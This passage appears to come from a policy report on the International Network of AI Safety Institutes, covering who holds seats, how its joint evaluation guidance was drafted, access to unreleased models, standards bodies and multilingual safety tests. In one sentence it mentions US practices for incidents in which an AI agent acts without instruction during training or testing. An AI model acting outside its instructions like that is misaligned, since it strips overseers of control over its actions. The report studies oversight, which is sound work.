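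The choice is harder for a government with money for perhaps twenty evaluators, because the two agendas compete for the same budget. A specialist in network attacks cannot easily audit a lender, and a lawyer who understands credit cannot build a cyber test, so each job needs its own specialists.

Both kinds of test require people who can design a fair sample, estimate uncertainty and recognise when the software has failed. An evaluator who learned these skills in one of the Network's joint tests could use them on the loan example if the lender opened its files. A test in Swahili can serve both purposes if it checks whether a model gives accurate medical advice and refuses to help with a crime.

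Some developing-country advocates want to begin with these shared skills. According to eTrade for all's report from the Dialogue, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides. In *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks for dedicated funding for regional auditing that could adapt to local conditions. A shared regional team would cost each country less than its own institute and could test both models and their uses, but the countries would still have to agree on what to test first.

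Most developing countries should probably start with deployed systems and rely on larger institutes for most frontier tests. National regulators have better access to local lenders and hospitals than foreign evaluators do, and nobody else is likely to do this work for them. They would still need a few people who could read a frontier evaluation and judge whether its warnings apply in their country. Some of the information those people would need is easier for Network members to get.

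### Does it explain the empty seats?

Orembo criticizes what the institutes measure and wants more African countries to take part in changing it. She calls Kenya's participation in the Network an encouraging first step and writes that countries outside it "deny themselves access to shape the safety agenda".

Different priorities do not seem to have kept developing countries out of the Network. No government is publicly known to have turned down an invitation because it disagreed with the Network's agenda, and Brazil, India, Nigeria and other non-members signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks. Pakistan did not sign it, but its delegate complained in Geneva of having no voice in the institutes' work, which suggests that its government was interested in that work.

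Different priorities also cannot explain why only Kenya is a member, because Nigeria and Rwanda share much the same concerns about informal workers, local languages and dependence on foreign models.

Priorities may still have affected membership indirectly. A government that cares most about internet access and data protection is unlikely to build an institute to test frontier models, and the founders may not have thought of a government without one as a partner. A government with those priorities might also have tried less hard to join. Records of which governments the founders approached, and which asked to join, would help show how much this mattered. For now, the different agenda better explains why developing countries are dissatisfied with the Network than why so few belong to it.

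## The view that invitations and alliances decide who joins

Nigeria and Rwanda signed the same summit texts as Kenya and have much the same concerns about AI, so neither factor explains why only Kenya, of the three, belongs to the Network. The reason may simply be that only Kenya was invited. On this view, a few governments built the Network from countries they already trusted, and that trust mattered more than skills or priorities.

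The order of events supports this view, because the members joined before anyone had published a rule about who could join. The US government named the ten members on 18 September 2024. When they met in San Francisco two months later, they still had "additional details of governance, structure, and meeting cadence" to discuss, according to NIST.

The earlier list from Seoul also seems to reflect diplomatic ties more than which countries had a safety institute. Its ten countries were the seven members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, plus Australia, the Republic of Korea and Singapore. According to CSIS's timeline, only four of them had launched an institute by then: Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

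### What the founding documents say about joining

None of the founding texts sets out an admission rule. The Seoul Statement of Intent, published by the UK Government, proposes a network "among key partners" and calls for cooperation based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". It also praises work to create or expand "public and/or government-backed institutions" for AI safety. Reciprocity could mean that members must contribute something in return for what they learn, but the statement does not define the word. Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that the signatories had in essence committed themselves to investing in institutes at home, but they praised such institutions without promising to found any.

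The UK government came closest to stating a criterion in a press release the same day, when it said the agreement would bring together "publicly backed institutions, similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". Applied strictly, that description would have excluded Kenya and Australia. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes uses a broader phrase, "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". On a generous reading, this covers the office of Kenya's technology envoy, but it might equally cover a ministry department in Lagos or Santiago. The founders were also describing who had come to San Francisco, not who could join later.

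The U.S. Department of Commerce called the nine countries and the EU "initial members", which IAPS took as a hint that the founders wanted to expand the Network. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, IAPS wrote that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible and was more a gathering of separate bodies than a single body.

When the UK Government announced the Network's new name in December 2025, it did not add a rule for admitting members either. It described the members as "representing major global economies", which does not fit Kenya well. The members may have agreed on a procedure in private, but they do not seem to have used it to admit anyone, since the AI Security Institute listed the same ten members in July 2026.

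### Kenya's ties with the United States

Kenya got its seat when its relations with Washington were unusually close. On 23 May 2024, two days after the Seoul Statement, President Biden received President Ruto on the first state visit by an African leader since 2008. Biden announced that he would make Kenya a major non-NATO ally, a legal status that makes military cooperation and arms purchases easier but does not commit the United States to defend the country. The designation took effect in June, making Kenya the first country in sub-Saharan Africa to receive it.

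During the visit, the two governments also agreed to start their strategic dialogue on AI, and Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced plans for a data centre in Kenya. Kenya was also preparing to lead a police mission in Haiti that the United States was helping to pay for. Four months after the visit, the US Commerce and State departments named Kenya as a member of the Network.

No public document connects Kenya's seat with the state visit, its new status as an ally or the mission in Haiti, so the link is an inference. But officials who had just discussed AI cooperation with Nairobi would naturally have thought of Kenya when they wanted another member, and the State Department, which co-hosted the San Francisco meeting, had wider reasons to please a partner.

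Most other members are also American allies. Canada, France and the United Kingdom belong to NATO, while Australia, Japan and the Republic of Korea are, like Kenya, major non-NATO allies. Singapore is the only country in the Network in neither group, though its armed forces work closely with those of the United States.

But an alliance was clearly not enough to secure a seat. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Egypt are also major non-NATO allies, as is Pakistan, whose delegate complained in Geneva about having no voice in the institutes' work. New Zealand is an even clearer example because it has the same status, is rich, and shares intelligence with Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States through the Five Eyes partnership. It is also listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), but it has no seat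 in the Network. Israel, another close partner that joined the statement, has no seat either.

The United States had an interest in who belonged to the Network. Before the first meeting, the think tank CSIS described the Network as an opportunity to extend American leadership, since the practices it shaped would mostly affect American companies. CSIS also saw value in belonging to the same body as the EU's AI Office, which was about to write codes of practice for the developers of the most capable models. This was advice to the US government and does not show how officials chose the members.

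Kenya could add little to that technical work, but an African member made the Network look less like a group of rich countries. If the founders wanted one African partner for that reason, Kenya was an obvious choice, and they had less need to invite Nigeria or Rwanda as well. This is also an inference, though it would explain Africa's single seat better than Kenya's military ties do.

Opoku credits Kenya's own efforts and advises other African governments to "actively pursue membership rather than wait to be invited", but he does not cite an application from Kenya. The two accounts are compatible, since the envoy would have made Kenya easier to invite. Only records showing whether the Kenyan or the US government first suggested the seat could distinguish between them.

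### Reasons to keep the group small

The founders may have kept the list short without wanting to exclude anyone. Institutes that want to compare methods have to work through their differences with one another, and going from ten members to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Members with similar laboratories and similar ideas about testing also have fewer differences to settle.

Trust is another reason. If an institute finds a way to make a model plan a cyberattack when it would normally refuse, other institutes need to know the technique to test for it, but sharing it with each additional government raises the risk of a leak. According to IAPS, institutes may prefer to withhold elicitation techniques and details of how a system is built. Developers may also be less willing to let an institute test a model if they know it will share the results widely. IAPS suggests that some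 methods for evaluating national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence.

These are good reasons to restrict some information, but they do not explain which countries are members. Kenya, Japan and Singapore are in the Network but not in Five Eyes, while New Zealand is in Five Eyes but not in the Network. Much of the Network's known work is also not secret. Its first joint test used a model that anyone could download, and its first guidance document is public.

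IAPS itself lists several things that institutes can share at very low risk, such as evaluation software, lessons from setting up an institute, and views on which models to test. The members could therefore admit more countries to this work and keep sensitive results within a smaller group.

A small group may also agree quickly on a method that countries outside the Network then ignore, since they have less reason to adopt it. A group that is too small could therefore end up with the fragmentation it was meant to prevent. CSIS warns that a company could face ten different measures of safety in ten jurisdictions, which would be inefficient and often too expensive.

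### India's institute and its absence from the Network

India is a better test of the alliance view than Kenya, because its relations with the United States changed sharply after the Network began. India has also been planning an institute for about as long as the Network has existed.

India joined the ministerial statement at Seoul in May 2024 but was not among the governments that adopted the Statement of Intent. A month later, in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued that a national institute would secure India's place in international discussions of AI safety. They pointed out that Singapore had designated an existing university centre as its institute, an option also open to India.

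In October 2024 officials from India's IT ministry, MeitY, consulted companies, universities and civil-society groups about an institute that would set standards but not regulate. They asked how it could work with institutes in other countries, according to the Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. So India was interested in such cooperation before the Network first met, though Washington had already announced the members.

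Some Indian commentary has not clearly distinguished the summit from the Network. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* cites the ministerial statement and then discusses what India's institute should do "as part of this global network". But signing that statement did not make India a member of the Network.

The Indian government announced the institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a central hub within the government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, with universities and companies taking on individual projects. On its website, IndiaAI says the institute "has been established" and will develop approaches to safety that are "relevant to the developing world". But Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) still referred to "ongoing efforts" to establish it.

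On 7 October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, told a conference in New Delhi that the mission had 13 projects on safe and trusted AI and intended to add more once the institute was formally constituted (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). India therefore seems to be funding safety research through the planned partners, while the institute still does not formally exist 20 months after it was announced. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark".

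India's official priorities give limited support to the view that it wants a different agenda. One of the seven principles in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) is "Innovation over Restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal. But the guidelines also recommend access to computing and reliable test data for safety evaluations. The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead* adds that, under the guidelines, the institute would help set standards and collaborate with international bodies. The United States has kept its seat even though it has also moved away from the language of safety since 2025.

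India's entry into Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on supply chains for chips and AI, was more likely the result of better relations with the United States than of greater technical capacity. The United States left India out when it launched the agreement in December 2025. India joined on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit it was hosting in New Delhi, and signed a statement on an AI partnership with the United States. Laskar reports in *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* that the two countries had recently reached an understanding on trade, after which President Trump cut tariffs on Indian goods from 50 to 18 per cent. India could hardly have gained many engineers or chip factories in two months.

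In Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026), an Indian adviser said that Pax Silica would give India a "seat at the table in shaping the global AI order". On 15 November 2026, India went on to sign a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, along with nine other countries listed in Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026). Six of the ten signatories are members of the Network: Australia, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya did not sign. Kenya belongs to the Network and India to Pax Silica, both of which the United States helped to create, which suggests that Washington's choice of partners changed between 2024 and 2026.

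India was still not on the Network's July 2026 list, and there is no sign that it has joined since. Its absence suggests that good relations with Washington may not be enough to secure an invitation. However, the reason may not be specific to India, because no other country has joined either. Britain also now coordinates the Network, so the United States might not be able to bring India in even if it wanted to.

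Other members seem willing to work with India. Singapore and Canada led a working group with India at the New Delhi summit, and that group led to a separate network of institutions that use AI in scientific research, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The AI Security Institute presented the Network's own plans that month with the Indian summit in mind.

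No official reason for India's absence is publicly known, and neither is any Indian request to join. Shrivastava said India should be consulted on AI safety rules, but he was objecting to talks between the United States and China and, in the published account, did not mention the Network. S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, has stressed "strategic autonomy", a phrase Indian governments often use to defend their freedom from alliances. But in Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*, he was talking about the risk that foreign AI models would carry Indian data abroad.

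A more ordinary explanation is that India's institute is unfinished. India may be waiting until it has a body to send, or the members may be waiting until it does. India also had no single group of ministries to steer its position on AI governance until the government set one up in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*. Neither gap had to keep India out, since Kenya and Australia joined without an institute.

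### Three explanations and nine countries

The table compares Kenya with six countries that have no seat, and with Germany and Italy to check whether wealth is enough to get one. "Summit texts" are the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Paris statement. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

| Country | Institute or equivalent | Request or refusal to join | Alignment | Other AI bodies and texts |
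|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (member) | None visible | Joined in 2024; unclear whether it applied | Major non-NATO ally of the US since 2024 | All three summit texts; very probably WAICO |
| India | Announced in 2025, not yet formally constituted in October 2026 | None publicly known | BRICS member; close to the US without a formal alliance | All three summit texts; Pax Silica |
| Brazil | Reported as emerging; status unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Major non-NATO ally since 2019; BRICS member | Bletchley; OECD principles; WAICO |
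| Chile | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OECD member; free trade agreement with the US | All three summit texts; OECD principles |
| Nigeria | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | BRICS partner since 2025 | All three summit texts |
| Rwanda | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No formal alliance with the US | All three summit texts |
| South Africa | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | BRICS member | Paris; WAICO |
| Germany | Reported as emerging; status unconfirmed | Signed the Seoul Statement of Intent; no separate seat | NATO, G7 and EU member | OECD principles; EU seat in the Network |
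| Italy | Unconfirmed | Signed the Seoul Statement of Intent; no separate seat | NATO, G7 and EU member | OECD principles; EU seat in the Network |

The entries for Brazil and Germany come from All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, which places both in a "second wave" of institutes with Canada, India and Israel. Being listed there is weak evidence that either country has a working institute, because India's is not yet formally constituted.

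Skills and money do not explain Kenya's membership, since it joined without an institute. They also do not easily explain the absence of Chile, a high-income country, or of India, which by August 2025 was offering researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 subsidised AI chips, according to MeitY. Those who think skills and money decide membership could reply that India still lacks the right institution, but the founders did not require one of Kenya. Their explanation fits Rwanda better, since a small low-income country would struggle to pay for an institute.

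Different priorities cannot explain why Kenya joined when Nigeria and Rwanda did not, and they do not easily explain the absence of Chile and India, which also signed the Bletchley Declaration. They might explain why a government chose not to apply, but none of the nine is confirmed to have made that choice.

Alliances could explain why Kenya is in the Network and why South Africa, which belongs to BRICS and to China's new AI organisation, is not. But they don't explain Brazil's absence unless its BRICS membership outweighs its status as an American ally. Chile is absent too, though it has no obvious quarrel with any founder and has signed almost everything the summits produced. India was also still outside the Network five months after it joined Pax Silica.

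Germany and Italy are rich, belong to NATO and had signed the founding text, yet they don't have their own seats, which at first seems to contradict every view. IAPS says they take part only through the EU. That is a reasonable explanation, but France is also in the EU and has its own seat. France had a long-established evaluation laboratory and was due to host the next summit, so either its skills or its diplomatic position could account for the difference.

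The invitation view is harder to refute because it can explain almost anything. If every member was invited and every absent country was not, the explanation only restates the membership list. To be useful, it has to predict whom the founders would invite, but American alliances don't predict that well enough.

A combination fits the table better. The founders could have started with the leaders' list from Seoul, let the EU represent Germany and Italy, added one African country with close ties to Washington, and admitted nobody else. This would account for all ten seats without assuming that anyone rejected India or Chile. But such an explanation is easy to construct once the result is known, and it does not explain why no new members have been admitted since 2024.

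Ten members are too few for a statistical test of these explanations. If the founders had chosen at random from the three African countries that joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement, Kenya would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the seat, so its close ties with Washington may not explain its selection. The ten seats are also not independent pieces of evidence, because the same few governments drew up most of the list within four months.

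## Whether a seat gives a country influence over standards and tests

Kenya belongs to the Network but has no institute that could run the Network's tests. Its seat may still be valuable if members write the methods that evaluators elsewhere later adopt. The Network's first guidance document is the best case to examine because most of the texts behind it are public. The document went from an American draft to a joint publication in less than six months.

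### From an American draft to joint guidance

In December 2025 the US centre hosted the other members, along with companies and technical organisations, in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations, in which software, often itself a language model, scores each answer. On 30 January 2026 the centre released a draft of its own guidance on them, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They reflect the centre's experience of "partnering with leading U.S. AI organizations" and NIST's research on measurement.

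NIST invited comments on its draft of AI 800-2 by email until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform. A Kenyan university could also have commented, whether or not Kenya had a seat in the Network. But NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may never learn whose advice changed the text.

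On 13 February, two weeks after the draft came out, the Network published eight points of consensus and five open questions. The US centre issued its own statement the same day. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the consensus reflected many of the centre's "ongoing efforts", including its draft guidance. The centre said it took part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

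Other members presumably also pursue their own interests but say so less openly. The claim of influence is more interesting, though the agency making it has a reason to exaggerate.

The Network's guidance of July 2026 largely supports the claim. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), published under the initials of the Network's new name, refers readers to the American draft about ten times. Its two main parts, on choosing and running evaluations, have almost the same titles as the first two of the draft's three sections. The draft's third section, on analysing and reporting results, has no counterpart because the members left the interpretation of results for later. The guidance still cites the initial public draft, so part of it depends on a text that NIST may change.

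The Americans did not decide everything. Their draft calls the work of getting a model to perform at the right level "performance optimization", but the members preferred "capability elicitation", the British institute's term. The members also took a method for dividing up test questions from a British protocol, and advice on choosing a metric from Singapore's *Starter Kit*, a manual for testing AI applications. The San Diego meeting came before the American draft, so the draft may include some of the other members' ideas.

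### What an evaluator has to decide

The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI systems they neither develop nor buy. It covers only existing, automated tests of models. An evaluator first establishes why the test is needed, then defines exactly which ability it should measure, and then checks that it measures that ability. The last step is difficult because a model may pass a multiple-choice medical exam and still give a worried parent dangerous advice. An evaluator who wants to assess the advice therefore has to justify using the exam.

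The members advise evaluators choosing a benchmark to survey the public ones, read some of the questions, and check that it is hard enough to distinguish the best models. They also advise considering whether others have reported results on it, since evaluators can check their own scores against earlier ones. This is sensible, but it favours benchmarks already in use. A new test of health advice in Swahili would have no earlier scores, so an evaluator in a hurry might choose an established English one instead. The members also recommend two free software packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which come with many public benchmarks.

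The evaluator must then divide up the questions, because the score will be too high if it comes from the same questions used to adjust the instructions to the model. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, its members suggest using two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the set-up, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

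Splitting questions this way is difficult for anyone who has few of them. The institute in the first section's example had built 50 practice networks. If it followed these percentages, it would have only 10 to 15 left for the final score, and a result of 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 25 to 30 percentage points on either side, compared with 14 points using all 50. To keep 50 for the final score, it would need between 167 and 250 in total. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each set usually matters more than its share. Even so, somebody has to write the extra questions, and far fewer questions exist in Swahili than in English.

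Scoring rules can change the result even more. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and the evaluator allows five independent attempts per task. The table gives the expected score under three common rules.

| Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 40 per cent |
| A task counts if at least one attempt succeeds (1 − 0.6⁵) | 92 per cent |
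| A task counts if at least three attempts succeed | 32 per cent |

Under the guidance, evaluators may use any of the three rules if the rule fits the purpose of the test and they report which one they used. The second suits a cyberattack, where one success may be enough, and the third suits a service that asks the model several times and takes the majority answer.

An average can also hide poor results for one group of users. If a model answers 90 per cent of 900 English questions correctly but only half of 100 Swahili ones, its average is 86 per cent. The members suggest using worst-case figures to assess risk, but these would show the 50 per cent only if the evaluator had scored the two languages separately.

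When a language model scores answers, evaluators should compare its marks with human judgements on a sample of them. The members warn that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. For a Swahili test, the comparison requires people who read Swahili well and know the subject, and Kenya can supply them more easily than most members can.

The guidance lets a government choose its own priorities, but only within narrow limits. It does not explain how to build a new test, and it excludes AI agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It would be of little help to a regulator investigating the Nairobi lender from the earlier example.

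Singapore's companion paper would be more useful to that regulator because it deals with complete systems. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce real conditions, use test cases that resemble the system's actual work, and understand the local law. Evaluators of a hiring tool, for instance, would need to know the relevant fairness rules. This is closer to what Orembo wants than anything in the joint guidance, though it is only one institute's advice.

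### Who writes

| Text | Date | Known authors and contributors | Kenya's visible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of NIST AI 800-2 | January 2026 | US centre | None |
| Points of consensus | February 2026 | Network members jointly | Named as a member |
| Best practice document | July 2026 | "Network members"; Australia says it contributed | Named as a member |
| Companion papers | July 2026 | Singapore, Canada, France; Canada's paper also lists one by the EU | None |

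The British institute's summary mentions three companion papers. The Canadian one, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government's industry department (ISED), mentions a fourth, from the Safety Unit of the EU's AI Office. There is no sign of a Kenyan author on any of the texts. Kenyan officials may have commented on drafts of the joint guidance, which names no individual authors, but neither they nor the Network has said so publicly. By contrast, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that Australia contributed through its new institute.

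Like Kenya, some rich members with institutes have little visible part in writing the guidance. Its bibliography includes work by American, British and Singaporean agencies and by the European Commission, but nothing from the governments of the other six members. Canada and France did write companion papers, but Kenya, Japan and the Republic of Korea have no visible authorship. Korea did test agents with Singapore, though, and Japan helped lead a joint exercise on agents.

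In February, the last of the eight points of consensus was that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, the AI Security Institute reported. The July guidance mentions languages in its opening sentence but gives evaluators no instructions about them, a change that should interest Kenya in particular. The omission is partly explained by the members' decision to put off most testing of safeguards. But that doesn't explain the lack of instructions for capability tests, which evaluators can automate as easily in Swahili as in English once they have the questions. It is unknown whether Kenya asked for the point to stay.

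Singapore's example is more encouraging for small countries. It has about six million people and no AI developer comparable to OpenAI, yet the guidance cites its manual repeatedly and recommends its software. When the members started writing, Singapore already had useful material and staff who could write more. Kenya has no equivalent manual or software. A short guide to testing models in Swahili, with a few hundred checked questions, would cost much less than a laboratory and might give Kenya more influence than more speeches would.

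### What evaluators do with the guidance

Third-party evaluators do not have to follow the Network's advice, and nobody has published a count of those who do. Evaluators will have more work either way, because in late September 2026 executives of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document with a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators still have no uniform set of rules, and they face potential conflicts of interest and an unequal relationship with the companies they assess.

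The science is unsettled too. In October 2026, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues wrote in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it remained unclear what a "good" evaluation was, or even what evaluators should test. They worked with people from the British institute, among others, so they would have known about the Network. Much of the uncertainty concerns agents, which the July guidance doesn't cover. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, described the situation to NPR as "a mess" and said that every step from a single model to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

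Developers also write about how outsiders should assess them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading developers, published a technical report on third-party assessments almost a year before the Network's guidance. The Forum says the right mix of assessments depends partly on how close a model is to a dangerous capability and what expertise the developer already has. The developer knows the most about both, so it has a strong position when discussing with an evaluator what to test.

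### Access to unreleased models

Developers sign voluntary agreements that give individual institutes access to models before deployment. In May 2026 the US centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

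These agreements would be hard to extend to the whole Network. Developers often give the American evaluators versions of a model with safeguards weakened or removed, and some testing can take place in classified settings. NIST describes the centre as industry's main contact within the US government and does not mention the Network.

The autumn 2026 dispute over Britain's early access to American models is even clearer evidence that a seat does not guarantee influence. The US government settled the dispute while Britain was coordinating the Network, and nothing suggests that the other members had a say. Kenya's agreement with Anthropic may lead to some access, but it came from direct talks with the company rather than through the Network.

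Membership might instead give a country access to confidential information. ISED suggests that evaluators who find ways around a model's safeguards could send the details securely to government bodies such as the Network's members. It also thinks these bodies are well suited to keeping test questions secret so that developers can't use them in training. Both ideas are proposals, and a member would need secure computers and trained staff to make use of them.

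A country may be able to get some test results without a seat. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme in which outside organisations and individuals submit their own test data and learn how leading models score on it. NIST does not share the data with developers, so they cannot train on it. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. It is unclear whether a Kenyan university would qualify, but if one did, it could learn how several models handle Kenyan material without asking any developer for permission.

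### The ISO committee and European law

The Network's guidance is not a technical standard. The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. It produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. National standards bodies join the committee either as participating members, which vote on drafts and are expected to take an active part, or as observing members, which receive the documents and may comment but have no vote in the committee's decisions.

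The Kenya Bureau of Standards represents Kenya at ISO. Whether it currently participates in SC 42 or only observes is unconfirmed, and the difference matters a good deal. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size. A near-final draft passes only if two-thirds of the participating members' votes support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. If 40 countries voted, 11 opponents could stop a draft. A group of African, Asian and Latin American countries could therefore force changes. That would be much harder in the Network, where these regions have few seats and the members have published no voting rules.

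Votes come late, though. Experts in working groups write the text over several years, and they would settle most of the choices described above, such as how to define an ability or score a test. A country that sends nobody to the working groups can do little more than accept or reject what others have written.

European law also spreads because governments copy it and because foreign companies that sell in Europe often find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The EU's data protection law has become a model for other countries, and Kenya's Data Protection Act contains a very similar right to avoid purely automated decisions. Okolo and Raji see the EU's AI Act beginning to have a similar influence.

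They also report the criticism that European rules fit poorly elsewhere, because societies, economies and the capacity to enforce the law differ. The AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. A regulator with a large staff can check whether a company has classified its product correctly and examine its paperwork, but where there are only a few inspectors, the law may burden small local firms, which are easy to find, and do little about foreign suppliers.

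Governments do not automatically copy the European model, however. One of the AI bills before Nigeria's House of Representatives provides for risk assessment but omits the AI Act's four risk levels, an omission Okolo and Raji consider a weakness. The African Union's strategy shares some wording with the Act but classifies risks differently. These governments seem to have taken what they wanted from the European model, at least on paper.

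European law could also give the Network's methods more force. Developers may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, a requirement the Network's guidance cites in a footnote. If the AI Office accepted the Network's methods as a way of meeting this requirement, developers would have a legal reason to use them. The EU belongs to the Network and wrote one of the companion papers, so it could influence both the methods and their legal effect, which no other member can do for so many of the largest developers.

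### Early authors or large powers?

One view is that those who write standards first set the defaults, and latecomers pay to meet them. The Network's guidance gives this view some support. NIST's structure appeared in the joint document within six months, and Canada's companion paper cites the same American draft and a report template from the US centre. Once evaluators have collected years of scores on a benchmark, they will be reluctant to abandon it. A country that joins later may have to translate questions, rewrite software or pay for certification before others accept its results. China's advocates of a UN-centred system appear to share the concern about timing, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want widely accepted frameworks and standards "at the earliest opportunity".

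If this is right, Kenya was wise to join in 2024 but has used its seat too little. But the disadvantages of joining late are easy to overstate. Inspect and Moonshot are free, and a new institute that adopts them saves months of work. The American guidance is still a draft, and the Network left most of the field, including agents, for later documents, so a government that started an institute next year would still find much of the guidance unwritten.

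The other view is that developers and the largest powers set practice regardless of who sits in the Network. Okolo and Raji write that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards that others have to follow. The access agreements fit this view well, and so does much of the US centre's recent work. In October 2026 the American company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre to study how models handle requests with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale had already run about 30 frontier models on it. (CAISSI is short for the centre's latest name.) The other nine members seem to have had no part in choosing the questions.

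The United States has also moved first on agents, the subject of the Network's next guidance. NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which an agent acts without instruction during training or testing. Members of NIST's consortium commented on them, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. President Trump has rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). His administration is therefore unlikely to let nine other governments decide how it tests American models.

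But this view doesn't explain Singapore, which is neither a large power nor the home of a leading developer. It also doesn't explain why the US centre hosts the Network's meetings and advocates for American interests there. The centre would have little reason to do so if the Network had no influence on practice. Perhaps the centre sees the Network as an easy way to spread methods it has already chosen. Even then, joint guidance would affect what evaluators do, at least outside the United States.

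Both views are probably partly right. Large powers and developers control access to unreleased models, and a seat has made no visible difference to that. But a small member with something useful to contribute can get it into the written guidance on methods. Kenya's experience so far doesn't show whether the other members would have adopted a Kenyan proposal, because there is no public sign that it made one.

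Two upcoming documents could provide better evidence. If NIST's final guidance adopts ideas that first appeared in the Network's July text, the Network is influencing its most powerful member. The Network's upcoming guidance on agents can also be compared with the American practices. Close agreement would be ambiguous, since engineers may reach the same conclusions independently, but instructions on testing in several languages would be hard to attribute to the United States. Drafts with each member's comments would be even better evidence, if the Network published them.

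Evaluators' reports would show whether the Network's methods are used in practice, because readers can see whether a report divides its questions into the three sets and which software and benchmarks it uses. If evaluators in countries outside the Network adopt these methods, and spend money converting older tests to match, then helping to write the methods early gives a country the influence that advocates claim. A seat gives much less influence if evaluators instead follow requests from developers and their largest customers that differ from the Network's advice. Evaluators who have worked with both could say which they followed when the two conflicted.

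## Whether safety tests carry over to other languages and settings

Evaluators in rich countries do most of the testing of AI models, much of it in English. A Kenyan ministry that relies on their results needs to know whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in Swahili, and whether a model that gives sound medical advice in a test would also do so in a clinic. The Network's members have run three joint exercises, which mainly concern the language question.

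In the first exercise, in November 2024, the US institute tested Llama 3.1 405B partly by asking it general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did substantially better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, a West African language. The questions measured knowledge, so the results could not show whether the model's safeguards worked in Swahili. No African institution had a documented part in the analysis.

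### The same prompts in ten languages

The second exercise did test safeguards. Nine of the Network's ten members, all except the United States, are listed as carrying it out in the period up to February 2025. Singapore led it, with Japan as co-lead. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

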